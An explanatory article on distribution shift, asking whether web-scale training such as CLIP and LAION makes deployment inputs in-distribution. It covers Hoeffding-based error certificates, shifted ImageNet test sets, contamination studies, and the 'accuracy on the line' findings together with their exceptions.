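# Does web-scale, diverse training data make deployment inputs effectively in-distribution?

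## What a statistical guarantee assumes about its data

A machine-learning classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an answer, such as the name of the object in it. Developers measure its error rate on labelled examples kept out of training, and they want the result to hold for the inputs the system receives in use. Statistics can turn this measurement into a guarantee, at a chosen level of confidence, that the error rate lies below some bound. The guarantee requires the inputs in use to come from the same source, in the same proportions, as the test examples, and in practice they rarely do. One common reply is that training sets of hundreds of millions of items from the web cover so much variety that hardly any input counts as new. Researchers disagree about how far this is true.

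### A certificate from 10,000 photographs

The condition concerns the data's distribution, which is the set of probabilities with which inputs and their correct answers occur in a given source. Supervised learning, which trains on examples with correct answers, "begins with a distribution over pairs (x, y)" (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*), where x is the input and y is the answer. Nobody can inspect such a distribution directly, so researchers collect a test set from it and treat the error rate on the test set as a proxy for the error rate on the whole distribution. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) point out in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that essentially all evaluation in machine learning rests on this step.

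For example, a delivery firm might want a model to sort photographs of parcels into damaged and intact. The firm collects 10,000 photographs that were not used to build the model, has its staff label them, and runs the model on them. The model gets 200 wrong, an error rate of 2%. Its true error rate on all the photographs the same source could produce may be somewhat higher, because the sample may have been easier than average by chance.

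Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how much luck can explain. For a fixed classifier and n independent test examples, the chance that the measured error falls short of the true error by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting that chance equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for t gives the rule that appears in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026):

true error ≤ measured error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

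With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the second term is √(2.996 / 20,000) = 0.0122, or 1.22 percentage points. The firm can state with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 3.2%. Such a statement is a certificate, and the 10,000 photographs are the certification sample. The 95% means that if the firm repeated the procedure many times with fresh samples, the bound would fall below the true error rate in at most one repetition in twenty.

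The margin shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so halving it to 0.61 points takes 40,000 photographs. A sharper formula is Langford's binomial tail inversion, which *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) sets out. It finds the highest true error rate at which 200 or fewer mistakes in 10,000 would still happen 5% of the time. On the firm's data, that lowers the ceiling to roughly 2.25%, but the method needs the same assumption about where the photographs came from.

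That assumption is called i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that every example is a separate draw from one fixed distribution. Ten photos of the same parcel would break independence, since they count as ten examples but carry little more information than one. Changing the camera halfway through would mean the examples were no longer identically distributed. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) adds, in its formal version of the theorem, that the test examples must also be independent of the training set. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* gives a second, much looser bound that holds even if the firm used the same examples to pick its classifier from among all linear ones (classifiers that add up weighted measurements and compare the total with a threshold). For inputs with 100 measurements each, that bound adds about 72 percentage points to the measured error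 on 10,000 examples, compared with 1.22 points for examples held back from training.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution, and its formula has no term describing the inputs. This makes it convenient but easy to misread, because the resulting 3.2% applies only to the distribution that produced the sample. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about ordinary test scores, which are evidence of performance only on new samples from "exactly the same distribution".

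### Pretraining data, certification sample, deployment

Most developers of classifiers now start with a model that has had a broad first stage of training, called pretraining, usually on data from the web. They then adapt it or use it as it stands. The parcel firm therefore has three distributions to consider. The pretraining data might be several hundred million web images. The certification sample is the firm's own 10,000 photographs. The deployment distribution covers the photographs the model will sort in use, say next winter. The certificate applies to deployment if the certification sample matches the deployment distribution. The pretraining data affect the calculation only through the number of mistakes the finished model makes.

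An example with invented numbers illustrates what broad pretraining can and cannot do here. Suppose the firm collected its sample in summer, and 9,500 of the photographs show parcels in daylight and 500 show them under lamps, while in winter 30% of all photographs are taken under lamps. The firm can choose between two models, and broader pretraining has helped one of them cope with poor light.

| | Errors on 9,500 daylight photographs | Errors on 500 lamplight photographs | Certified ceiling | Error rate in winter |
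|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow pretraining | 95 (1%) | 105 (21%) | 3.2% | 7.0% |
| Broad pretraining | 180 (1.9%) | 20 (4%) | 3.2% | 2.5% |

Both models make 200 mistakes on the certification sample and receive the same certificate. In winter, the narrowly pretrained model makes more than twice as many errors as the certificate allows, while the broadly pretrained model stays within the limit. Broad pretraining does not make the winter data more like the certification sample, since lamplit photographs make up 5% of the sample and 30% of winter inputs whichever model the firm uses. The broadly pretrained model does better because its error rate depends much less on the lighting. At best, variety in pretraining makes a model's error less sensitive to a mismatch between certification and deployment data, and the certificate does not show whether this has happened.

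The firm could look at the lamplit photographs separately, if it had thought to check the lighting. But there are only 500 of them, so Hoeffding's margin grows to 5.5 points, and the upper bound on the better model's error rate under lamplight is 9.5%. Some bounds allow for a shift, but someone has to justify a figure for the size of that shift.

The change from summer to winter is a covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change in frequency or kind while the correct answer for each input stays the same, as when a crushed box is photographed under different lighting. In the notation of *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019), p(y|x), the probability of each answer given the input, does not change. Such a shift wouldn't harm a model that handled every kind of input correctly, but it can harm one that relies on something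 that merely tends to accompany the answer. Wang and colleagues give the example of telling tortoises from sea turtles. People mostly photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so the background alone predicts the label quite well, but it predicts the wrong label for a tortoise in the water.

In a concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes. If the firm decides in January to count dented corners as damage, the model would be wrong to pass a photograph that it correctly passed in December. The December certificate no longer applies, and this would be true even if it had been based on a sample ten times as large.

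### ImageNet, CLIP and LAION-400M

Much of the evidence on web-scale training comes from image recognition, where the common benchmark is ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version most researchers mean by the name. It has 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds, with 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The photographs come from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and from search engines, and crowd workers voted on whether each one showed the intended object. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found only five labeling errors.

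OpenAI's CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), learns from captions instead of a fixed list of classes. It was trained on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying text, collected from public sources on the internet. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second network does the same for each caption. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 pairs and adjusts both networks so that an image's numbers become more similar to those of its own caption and less similar to those of the other captions in the batch.

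CLIP can classify pictures without training on the task's labelled examples, which researchers call zero-shot use. To sort photographs into ImageNet's classes, one writes a short caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", runs the captions through the text network, and picks for each photograph the caption whose numerical representation is closest to the photograph's. CLIP's best model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier that learned from all 1.28 million labelled training images.

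Radford and colleagues built CLIP's pretraining dataset by searching for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, rather than by sampling the web at random. They kept at most 20,000 pairs per query to cover many visual concepts roughly evenly. The distribution of the pretraining data therefore differs from that of web images at large and from that of any particular user's inputs. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the dataset is not public, so outsiders cannot examine it closely, and most replications of CLIP use the open LAION collections.

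The first large one is *LAION-400M*. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) extracted images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, together with the alternative text that web authors write for them. They removed very short texts, very small files and duplicates, then used CLIP to score how well each remaining image matched its text and discarded pairs with a similarity below 0.3. Some 413 million pairs remained. Because pairs that CLIP could not match had little chance of getting in, a model trained on LAION-400M learns from the part of the web that an earlier model already handled fairly well.

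### The shifted versions of ImageNet

To measure how models perform on other images, researchers have built test sets that share some or all of ImageNet's classes. Five of these test sets appear throughout the literature.

- ImageNet-V2 is a repeat of the original. Recht and colleagues gathered 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, from a similar period, and gave crowd workers the original labelling instructions.
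- ImageNet-Sketch, which Wang and colleagues assembled, has 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each class.
- ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 classes, among them cartoons, embroidery, toys and tattoos.
- ImageNet-A comes from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). Its 7,500 real-world images, also from 200 classes, are the ones that remained after its makers threw out every picture that a ResNet-50 could recognise.
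- For ObjectNet, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet*, had workers photograph objects in their own homes, with the rotation, background and viewpoint chosen at random. It has 50,000 images in 313 classes, of which ImageNet shares 113.

ImageNet-V2 is the mildest of these changes and perhaps the most instructive for anyone holding a certificate. The most accurate ImageNet model that Recht and colleagues tested had an error rate of 17.1% on the 50,000 validation images. Hoeffding's margin for a sample of that size is 0.55 points, so a certificate would have given an upper bound just under 18%. On ImageNet-V2's new photographs, the model's error rate was 27.8%. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points across the models they tested, which is too much to be chance, because the new test set of 10,000 images measures accuracy to within about one point.

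A certificate from those validation images would also have been open to objection, because researchers had tuned their models on them for years, which breaks the independence condition. Recht and colleagues think this tuning is unlikely to explain the drop in accuracy, because later models had gone through more of it than earlier ones yet lost less accuracy. They attribute the drop mainly to a difference between the two distributions, which arose despite their care to avoid it. By keeping only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, they could recover the original accuracies almost exactly, so small choices in cleaning the data accounted for most of the drop.

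The other test sets differ more from ImageNet. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that ImageNet's annotators had instructions to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings", so the sketches and most of the renditions are outside its distribution by design. On ObjectNet, the performance of well-known ImageNet models dropped by 40–45%.

Researchers call data in-distribution when they come from the same distribution as some reference dataset and out-of-distribution when they do not, so the terms mean little until one names the dataset. The reference is obvious for a model trained only on ImageNet, but not for CLIP. A sketch of a teapot is out-of-distribution relative to ImageNet, but the web collection used to train CLIP may contain many such sketches. Whether data are in-distribution also doesn't determine how well a model will do, even if accuracy on a shifted set often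 closely tracks accuracy on the original, as Miller and colleagues found for many models.

Radford and colleagues tested zero-shot CLIP on these five sets and on two sets of video frames. Compared with standard ImageNet models, CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted sets. As in the parcel firm's table, the sketches and home photographs stayed as far from ImageNet as before, but the new models' error rate depended much less on that distance. At least a quarter of the gap remained, and a certificate computed on ImageNet would still not have covered the shifted sets.

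## Three views of what web-scale training achieves

CLIP lost less accuracy than earlier models on sketches, home photographs and the other shifted versions of ImageNet, and researchers explain this in different ways. The coverage view is that CLIP's 400 million captioned training pictures include so many kinds of image that hardly anything a user supplies lies outside the training distribution. The transfer view is that varied training data teaches a model features that also work on inputs outside that distribution. The sceptical view is that the gains come mostly from training on pictures of the same kinds as the test pictures, and that the model still has trouble with rare cases and new conditions. Which view is right affects whether the parcel firm needs a new sample before winter.

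### The coverage view

Radford and colleagues give one of the plainest statements of the coverage view, though they call it "a naive assumption". In discussing the limits of their work, they write that CLIP does little about the underlying brittleness of deep learning and instead tries to get around it, in the hope that with such a large and varied dataset "all data will be effectively in-distribution".

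Their counterexample is MNIST, a standard beginner's dataset of small images of handwritten digits. CLIP reads digitally rendered text well, and such text is common in its pretraining data. On MNIST it gets only 88% of the digits right. Logistic regression on raw pixels, a much simpler model, does better, though it was trained on labelled MNIST digits and zero-shot CLIP was not. Handwritten digits are familiar images, yet when Radford and colleagues searched the 400 million pairs in the pretraining data, they found almost no near-copies of MNIST digits or images with similar content. CLIP also performed near chance at judging the distance to the nearest car in a photograph, a task they thought unlikely to appear in the pretraining data.

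The coverage view can survive this as a claim about almost all inputs. The argument then runs:

1. Models are reliable on inputs that resemble their training data, and fail mainly on inputs that do not.
2. People who use a model photograph and write about the same world as the people who filled the web, so a web-scale collection has examples of nearly every kind of input that users will supply.
3. If a kind that matters turns out to be missing, developers can collect or generate data of that kind and add it.

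Therefore almost all deployment inputs lie within the training distribution, and the model will handle them about as well as it handles data like its training data. Part of the argument's appeal is that it doesn't require models to handle anything truly new.

The second premise has good support for ordinary damage to images. ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark, adds blur, noise, weather effects and digital faults to ImageNet photographs. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found such faults in LAION-400M, and they think models trained on data of this kind have probably been exposed to every realistic corruption. In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, the blogger shash42 supports the third premise by arguing that developers can now train for almost any distribution they can describe. The post also gives a reason for doubt, since the number of such distributions grows combinatorially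 because everyone wants something slightly different.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) consider an objection to their own work on language models in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. Developers could aim to bring all common tasks in-distribution, and the usefulness of today's models may show that this is enough. They accept the objection as valid, but say developers who do this should openly acknowledge that it departs from the usual separation of training and test data. They also caution that interpolating between known examples, even perfectly, may not be equivalent in practice to handling new ones.

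Complete coverage would also not be enough to certify a model's error rate in use. The theory in *Contextures* (2025) includes a formal version of a related view. For models with broad pretraining, it treats subpopulation shift as the only case worth studying, meaning that the same kinds of input occur in pretraining and in use but in different proportions. If the correct answers stay the same and no kind of input is more than w times as common in use as in pretraining, the error rate in use is at most w times the error rate on the pretraining distribution. This bound is useful when w is 2, but w can be much larger. If handwritten digits make up one in 10,000 inputs in pretraining and one in 10 at a firm that processes forms, w is 1,000. A model that misreads every digit and gets everything else right has an error rate of 0.01% on the pretraining distribution and 10% at the firm, even though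 the pretraining data included every kind of input the firm uses.

Coverage is also hard to check. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the CLIP paper, that pretraining might amount to thousands of hours of practice that take no extra effort because they are already somewhere in the pretraining distribution. Sutskever replied that it is very hard to understand how a model relies on those data. He said any mistake might come from something that happened to have less support there, and he called "support" a loose term. It is therefore easy to explain any failure afterwards as a gap in the data. The view can be tested only if someone can identify the gaps beforehand, with a search like the one for MNIST digits. Outsiders often cannot run such a search because many developers disclose little or nothing about their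 pretraining data, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*.

### The transfer view

Someone who holds the transfer view can accept that the web leaves gaps, because the argument concerns what a model learns from variety:

1. Narrow training data let a model get by on clues that merely accompany the answer, such as the sea behind a sea turtle.
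2. In varied data these clues change from one source to the next while the animal's shape does not, so training favours features of the animal itself.
3. Features that have held up across many kinds of picture will probably hold up on another kind.

Therefore a model can be accurate on inputs from outside its training distribution, and the i.i.d. assumption can fail without raising the error rate much.

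Radford and colleagues similarly argue that a zero-shot model should not be able to exploit patterns peculiar to ImageNet, since it never trained on ImageNet. In a footnote they add that the model can still exploit accidental patterns shared by the pretraining and test data. If nearly all web images of sea turtles show them in the sea, another 100 million web images will not teach a model to ignore the water. The third premise is an extrapolation, and only experiments can show how far it holds.

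The MNIST result itself offers some support. CLIP scored 88%, compared with 10% for guessing among ten digits, even though its pretraining data contained almost no similar images.

The experiments in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) give an idea of how much variety is necessary. Small transformers, the type of network behind language models, learned tasks that each had a hidden direction, which can be pictured as a point on a sphere. The training tasks came from a cap around one pole, and the experimenters widened the cap from run to run. They then tested the models on tasks almost at the opposite pole, 175 degrees away. The models generalised to these tasks only when the cap extended about 120 degrees from its pole, and this threshold was nearly the same for networks of two, three and ten layers. A cap of 90 degrees covers half the sphere, so variety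 produced success on tasks unlike any in training, fairly abruptly, only once the training tasks spanned well over half of the possible directions.

The strongest evidence from full-sized models is LAION-C, which Li and colleagues built because they thought ImageNet-C no longer tested anything new. They invented six distortions that should hardly occur on the web. These rebuild the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, cut it into bent vertical lines, cover it with stickers, scramble it with digital glitches, overlay geometric shapes, or alternate its brightness in a checkerboard. By a standard measure of the distance between two image collections, LAION is about 70 from LAION-C and about 40 from ImageNet-C. They tested 58 vision models and had 19 people sort the pictures into the same 16 broad classes after viewing each for 2.5 seconds.

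The best model for each distortion did about as well as the best person on the mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, and far better on the other three. A few years earlier, people had easily outperformed models in such tests. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models have made real progress with unexpected input.

The accuracy of one large model, trained on LAION captions and then on ImageNet, still fell from 99.8% on the undistorted photographs to 88.2% on the checkerboards, 45.2% on the mosaics and 24.6% on the pictures with stickers. Some of this drop was deliberate, because Li and colleagues set the strongest distortions at a level where people or a standard model could do no better than chance. But when they trained the same model on distorted pictures, its score on the stickers rose to 67.4%, so the pictures held information that it had not been using. The photographs under the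 distortions came from ImageNet, so the objects were familiar, and a good result here is weaker evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar objects.

The models also made different mistakes from people. Agreement between their errors ranged from 0 to 0.4, on a scale where 0 means no more shared errors than chance and 1 means errors on exactly the same pictures. Li and colleagues suspect that the models use background pixels, among other clues. So a firm using such a model could not count on it to make errors where a person would expect them.

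shash42 observes that language models answer questions correctly despite misspellings and completely new phrasing, and adds that they handle many requests from outside their training distribution, for instance in coding, especially when a request combines things they have seen. The post gives no measurements, but shash42 usefully points out that generalisation is a matter of degree and depends on how far a request lies from the training data.

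### The sceptical view

CLIP could have scored well because its pretraining data included the test images. Radford and colleagues checked 35 evaluation datasets for this overlap. For each one, they ran a duplicate detector, set a threshold by inspecting the matches by hand, and separated the test images with a match in the pretraining data from those without. They then compared accuracy on the whole dataset with accuracy on the unmatched images.

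Nine datasets had no detectable overlap with CLIP's pretraining data, including MNIST and ObjectNet, whose photographs are newer than that data. The median overlap was 2.2% and the mean was 3.2%. Overlap rarely raised accuracy by more than 0.1 points. The largest gain was 0.6 points, on a dataset of bird photographs where 12.1% of the images had a match. A dataset that tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken had the most overlap, at 21.5%, but accuracy on it rose by only 0.2 points. Radford and colleagues think this may be because the captions of the matching pictures often didn't say where they were taken.

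They also name two weaknesses in the check. First, they could not verify how many copies the detector had missed among 400 million images. Second, the images with a match may be easier or harder than the rest, which can hide a benefit from the overlap. In one video dataset, many of the matches were all-black frames between scenes, so accuracy on the matched part looked 20 points worse.

Copying is therefore unlikely to explain much of CLIP's performance. But the check covers only sample contamination, meaning copies or near-copies of test examples in the training data. The sceptical view depends more on domain contamination, where the training data include material of the same kind or style as the test set without including the test examples. A particular cartoon from ImageNet-R may be missing from CLIP's data while thousands of other cartoons are there. The argument is:

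1. Models that trained only on ImageNet did badly on kinds of picture that ImageNet left out.
2. Web-scale collections contain those kinds of picture in quantity.
3. Much of CLIP's advantage goes away when researchers retrain it without them.

So high scores on the shifted test sets mostly reflect exposure to similar inputs in training. Today's models will do poorly on kinds of input that are scarce or absent on the web, as older models did on sketches.

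Mayilvahanan et al. (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, draw this conclusion from retraining CLIP on subsets of LAION, and write that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD [out-of-distribution] generalization". Li and colleagues also say that CLIP's high scores on the older benchmarks might come from a smaller gap between training and test data, which is why they wanted distortions that the web lacks.

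Spiesberger and colleagues find something similar in text. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model with public training data, for semantic duplicates, items that pose essentially the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a harder set from CodeForces. They then trained three models on data that included reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, at a rate they consider realistic. Accuracy on the other half was 10 to 11 points higher than after training without the reworded questions.

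Olmo 3's accuracy on a related set of detective puzzles did not change, which suggests that it had learned little beyond the benchmark's style. This evidence is weak, though, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on those puzzles to begin with. A separate experiment favours the transfer view. After training on reworded MBPP problems, Olmo 3 improved from 55.3% to 67.0% on a different programming benchmark.

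In his conversation with Patel, Sutskever says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever both expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first. He offers this as a possible reason why models have had much less economic effect than their high test scores would suggest. He is drawing an analogy and doesn't claim to have measured anything.

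Some gaps would remain however large the training data grew. Wang and colleagues accept that larger models cope better with many shifts, but note that training data cannot contain facts that emerge after it is collected. They also argue that an input is in-distribution only relative to a particular stage of training. A coding request in an odd format may resemble the pretraining data but not the data later used to teach the model to follow instructions, so the model could have the relevant knowledge and still fail to do what the user asked.

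### Where the views part

On both the coverage view and the sceptical view, CLIP succeeded on sketches because its training data contained many sketches. The two views differ over how much of what users supply is also common in the training data. The transfer view differs from both about what the model learned. Evidence can bear on these disagreements at six points.

- Does accuracy on one test set predict accuracy on another? If a model has learned general features, the two should rise together even when the second set is unfamiliar. A sceptic would expect the relationship to break down for kinds of input that the training data lack.
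- What made CLIP robust? The captions, the training method, the size of the dataset and the mixture of pictures in it are all candidates. On the transfer view, much of the advantage should survive the removal of sketches from the training data.
- How much had the model already met? Counting copies is not enough to answer this, and the count of similar material depends on where one draws the line between one kind of picture and another.
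- How do rare things fare? A web-scale collection can contain a concept and still have only a few examples of it. The coverage view needs a few examples to be enough, or developers to notice and add more.
- Which changes can no amount of variety cover? Facts that postdate the training data are one case, and a new rule about which parcels count as damaged is another.
- How does one get from good average accuracy to a guarantee? Broad coverage leaves the proportions in use unknown, and successful transfer to past test sets gives no upper bound on the error rate for the next one. Zhao grants that a broad mixture of training data makes many target domains "less exotic". But the target does not stay fixed, partly because a deployed model's own behaviour affects the data it goes on to receive. Zhao therefore compares keeping such a model reliable to monitoring a system that changes over time, rather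 than to certifying a classifier once.

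## Whether test accuracy predicts accuracy on shifted data

The models that Recht and colleagues tested were less accurate on ImageNet-V2 than on the original ImageNet test set, but the better a model did on the original, the better it did on ImageNet-V2. If this held for every change of data, developers could predict accuracy on shifted data from an ordinary test score, and violating the i.i.d. assumption would matter much less. Classical theory is less precise. As Miller and colleagues summarise it, the known bounds guarantee only that a model's accuracies on two distributions differ by no more than some measure of the distance between them. If that distance is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a model with 90% accuracy on the first distribution could have anything from 60% to 100% on the second.

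### Over 3,000 models on a scatter plot

Miller and colleagues measured the relationship directly, in three steps:

1. Train many models on data from one distribution, varying the type of model, its settings, the random starting point and the amount of training data.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out data from that distribution (the original accuracy) and on data from a second distribution (the shifted accuracy).
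3. Plot each model as a point, with original accuracy on one axis and shifted accuracy on the other.

"Accuracy on the Line" (Miller et al., 2021) reports about 100,000 evaluations of more than 3,000 trained models. For many pairs of datasets, plotting each model's accuracy on the original test set against its accuracy on the shifted data gave points close to a straight line, a pattern now known as accuracy on the line.

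The line is straightest when both axes use the probit scale. A one-point gain in accuracy halves the errors at 98% but removes only 2% of them at 50%. The probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, accounts for this by stretching the scale near 0% and 100%. It converts an accuracy into the point on a normal (bell-shaped) curve with that share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2.

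The table gives some of the fits. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the straight line accounts for, so a perfect fit has an R² of 1.

| Original data | Shifted data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) | CINIC-10 (the same classes, with pictures from ImageNet) | 0.991 | 949 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
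| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras at new locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras at new locations | 0.536 | 63 |

The satellite images matter most for anyone deploying a model, because they change over time, as the inputs to any system do. For these images, the linear relationship between test accuracy and accuracy on shifted data held almost perfectly. The fit was looser for the wildlife photographs. Models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models without that pretraining, and for the models without it, the line left nearly half the variation unexplained.

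On CIFAR-10, neural networks fell on the same line as much older methods such as nearest neighbours, which gives a picture the label of the training pictures most like it. Training for longer, changing the settings, or using only 1% to 80% of the training set changed a model's accuracy but kept it on the same line. More data of the same kind therefore raised accuracy on both test sets, with the two gains in a fixed ratio.

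Suppose that for the parcel firm's photographs, a hypothetical line from summer to winter accuracy has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.3 on the probit scale. A model with 90% accuracy in summer has a probit value of 1.28. Multiplying by 0.9 and subtracting 0.3 gives 0.85, which corresponds to about 80% accuracy in winter. A model with 95% accuracy in summer goes from 1.64 to 1.18, or about 88%. The firm could forecast both results and would rightly choose the second model. But that model's error rate still rises from 5% to 12%, and a certificate from the summer photographs would have set a ceiling on the error rate far below 12%. A model with 99% accuracy in summer would reach about 96.4% in winter, a small drop in percentage points but more than three times as many errors.

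The firm needs labelled winter photographs to test at least some models before it can fit the line. Even then, the line describes how those models behaved and doesn't limit how large the next model's errors can be.

### A mathematical model of the line

Miller and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why accuracies on two different distributions should have such a simple relationship. The model has two equally common classes. Inputs from one class form a cloud of points around a centre μ in d-dimensional space, and inputs from the other form a cloud around −μ. Both clouds have standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the class from the sign of the weighted sum of an input's coordinates.

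For such a classifier, accuracy on the probit scale equals θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖). This is the distance from the centre of a cloud to the classifier's boundary, measured in standard deviations. In the shifted data, the centre moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the spread becomes γσ. Putting the new values into the formula gives

shifted probit accuracy = (α/γ) × original probit accuracy + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

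The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second term differs between classifiers and would scatter the points around the line. In high dimensions it almost vanishes, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, its size is at most (β/γσ) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / d). If β/γσ is 0.5 and δ is 0.05, this bound is 0.004 in 100,000 dimensions, which changes accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. In 100 dimensions the bound is 0.14, enough to change accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

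The result depends on Δ, the change in the data, being independent of θ, which determines what the classifier relies on. An adversary who knows the classifiers can break this independence by choosing a Δ that greatly reduces the accuracy of some but not others. Pretraining on other data can also break it if those data carry information about the shift, and pretrained models may then be more accurate on the shifted data than the line predicts.

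Whether accuracy on shifted data is linearly related to test accuracy also depends on how the data vary. If the original data vary much more in some directions than in others, adding noise that is equal in all directions should break the linear relationship. Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10. When they added equal noise in every direction to the test images, R² was only 0.44. When they gave noise of similar magnitude the same pattern of variation as the images, R² rose to 0.93, so the size of a shift does not by itself determine whether the relationship holds.

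This account is incomplete. The line it predicts always passes through the point where both accuracies are 50%, but the measured lines do not. The proof also covers only linear classifiers, although nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same line in a simulation. The account is mainly useful for identifying which shifts are likely to cause errors. For example, a classifier that recognises sea turtles by the water around them can handle most random changes to a photograph but can fail on pictures of turtles on a beach.

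### Tissue slides from a new hospital

Miller and colleagues found the clearest exception in Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from breast cancer patients at several hospitals. The task is to tell whether a small patch contains tumour. The shifted test set comes from a hospital that is missing from the training data and that stains and scans its slides differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on slides from the original hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. A certificate computed on those original slides would be nearly the same for the best and worst of these models.

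Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, so random initialization alone does not explain it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not reduce the spread either. Data augmentation did, but much of it remained. Miller and colleagues suspect that the similarity of patches from the same slide contributes. In a synthetic version of the problem built from CIFAR-10, making the test examples resemble one another in this way increased the spread much more than doing the same to the training examples.

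Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found a trade-off between accuracy on the original test data and accuracy at a new hospital. They took ten networks that differed only in the random seed of their earlier training and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten new seeds and one to ten passes over the data, which gave 1,000 models. Within nearly every one of the ten networks, the versions with higher original accuracy had lower accuracy at the new hospital. Because the differences in original accuracy were small, they also trained groups of 24 last layers with a penalty for relying on the same features. These models covered a wider range, and their accuracy at the new hospital first rose with original accuracy and then fell.

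Earlier studies had not reported such reversals. Teney and colleagues think this is because of how researchers sampled their models. When Teney's team kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks on one chart, the downward slopes disappeared and left a vertical band, as in a large earlier study. Many researchers also discard every model that falls short of the best accuracy on the original data, and the discarded models may be the ones that do best on shifted data.

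Teney and colleagues then examined five more datasets and found reversals, to differing extents, on four. One of the four was Waterbirds, a standard test of whether a model relies on the background of a picture. These results show that reversals occur in real data but give little evidence of how often. Teney and colleagues concede that the frequency is difficult to estimate, and their Camelyon17 experiment retrained only a single layer.

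Their explanation is spurious correlations, such as the one between sea turtles and water, that fail or reverse in other data. In a simple linear setting, they prove that adding a spuriously correlated feature can lower a model's error on the original data while raising it on the shifted data. When this happens, a developer who picks the model that scores best on the original test set will pick one that uses the harmful feature.

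### When more data of the same kind lowers shifted accuracy

Teney and colleagues doubt that a larger training set would fix this, because drawing more samples from a biased distribution does not remove the bias. Two later studies examined what happens as the training set grows.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that wrong training labels can make the correlation between original and shifted accuracy negative. They trained networks to tell whether an MNIST digit was below five, using coloured digits whose colour was correlated with the answer. They made some of the training labels wrong and trained the networks until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones. The shifted test set had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and answer. Original and shifted accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but when many were,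 shifted accuracy fell as original accuracy rose.

They repeated the test with more than 400 networks on satellite images, after making the labels correlate with the region of the world and corrupting each label with probability 0.5. Among networks that fitted every noisy label, higher test accuracy went with lower accuracy on shifted data. The two accuracies rose together among networks that fitted clean labels, so the spurious correlation alone did not reverse the relationship in these experiments. The accuracies also rose together, though less closely, among networks that had not memorised all the noisy labels, for instance because training stopped early. Because the noise was extreme, the experiments are better evidence of how the relationship can reverse than of how often it does.

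The mechanism works through nuisance features, which have no bearing on the task, such as a speck in the corner of an image. Sanyal and colleagues consider a linear classifier that gives some weight to many of these features. On the original data they do little harm, because they are as likely to raise the classifier's total as to lower it. The proof assumes a shift that leaves the useful features alone and moves the nuisance features, on average, toward the wrong answer. Each feature's effect is tiny, but the average effects add up in proportion to the number of features, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. With enough nuisance features, their combined effect exceeds the margin by which the classifier was right, and it gets the input wrong.

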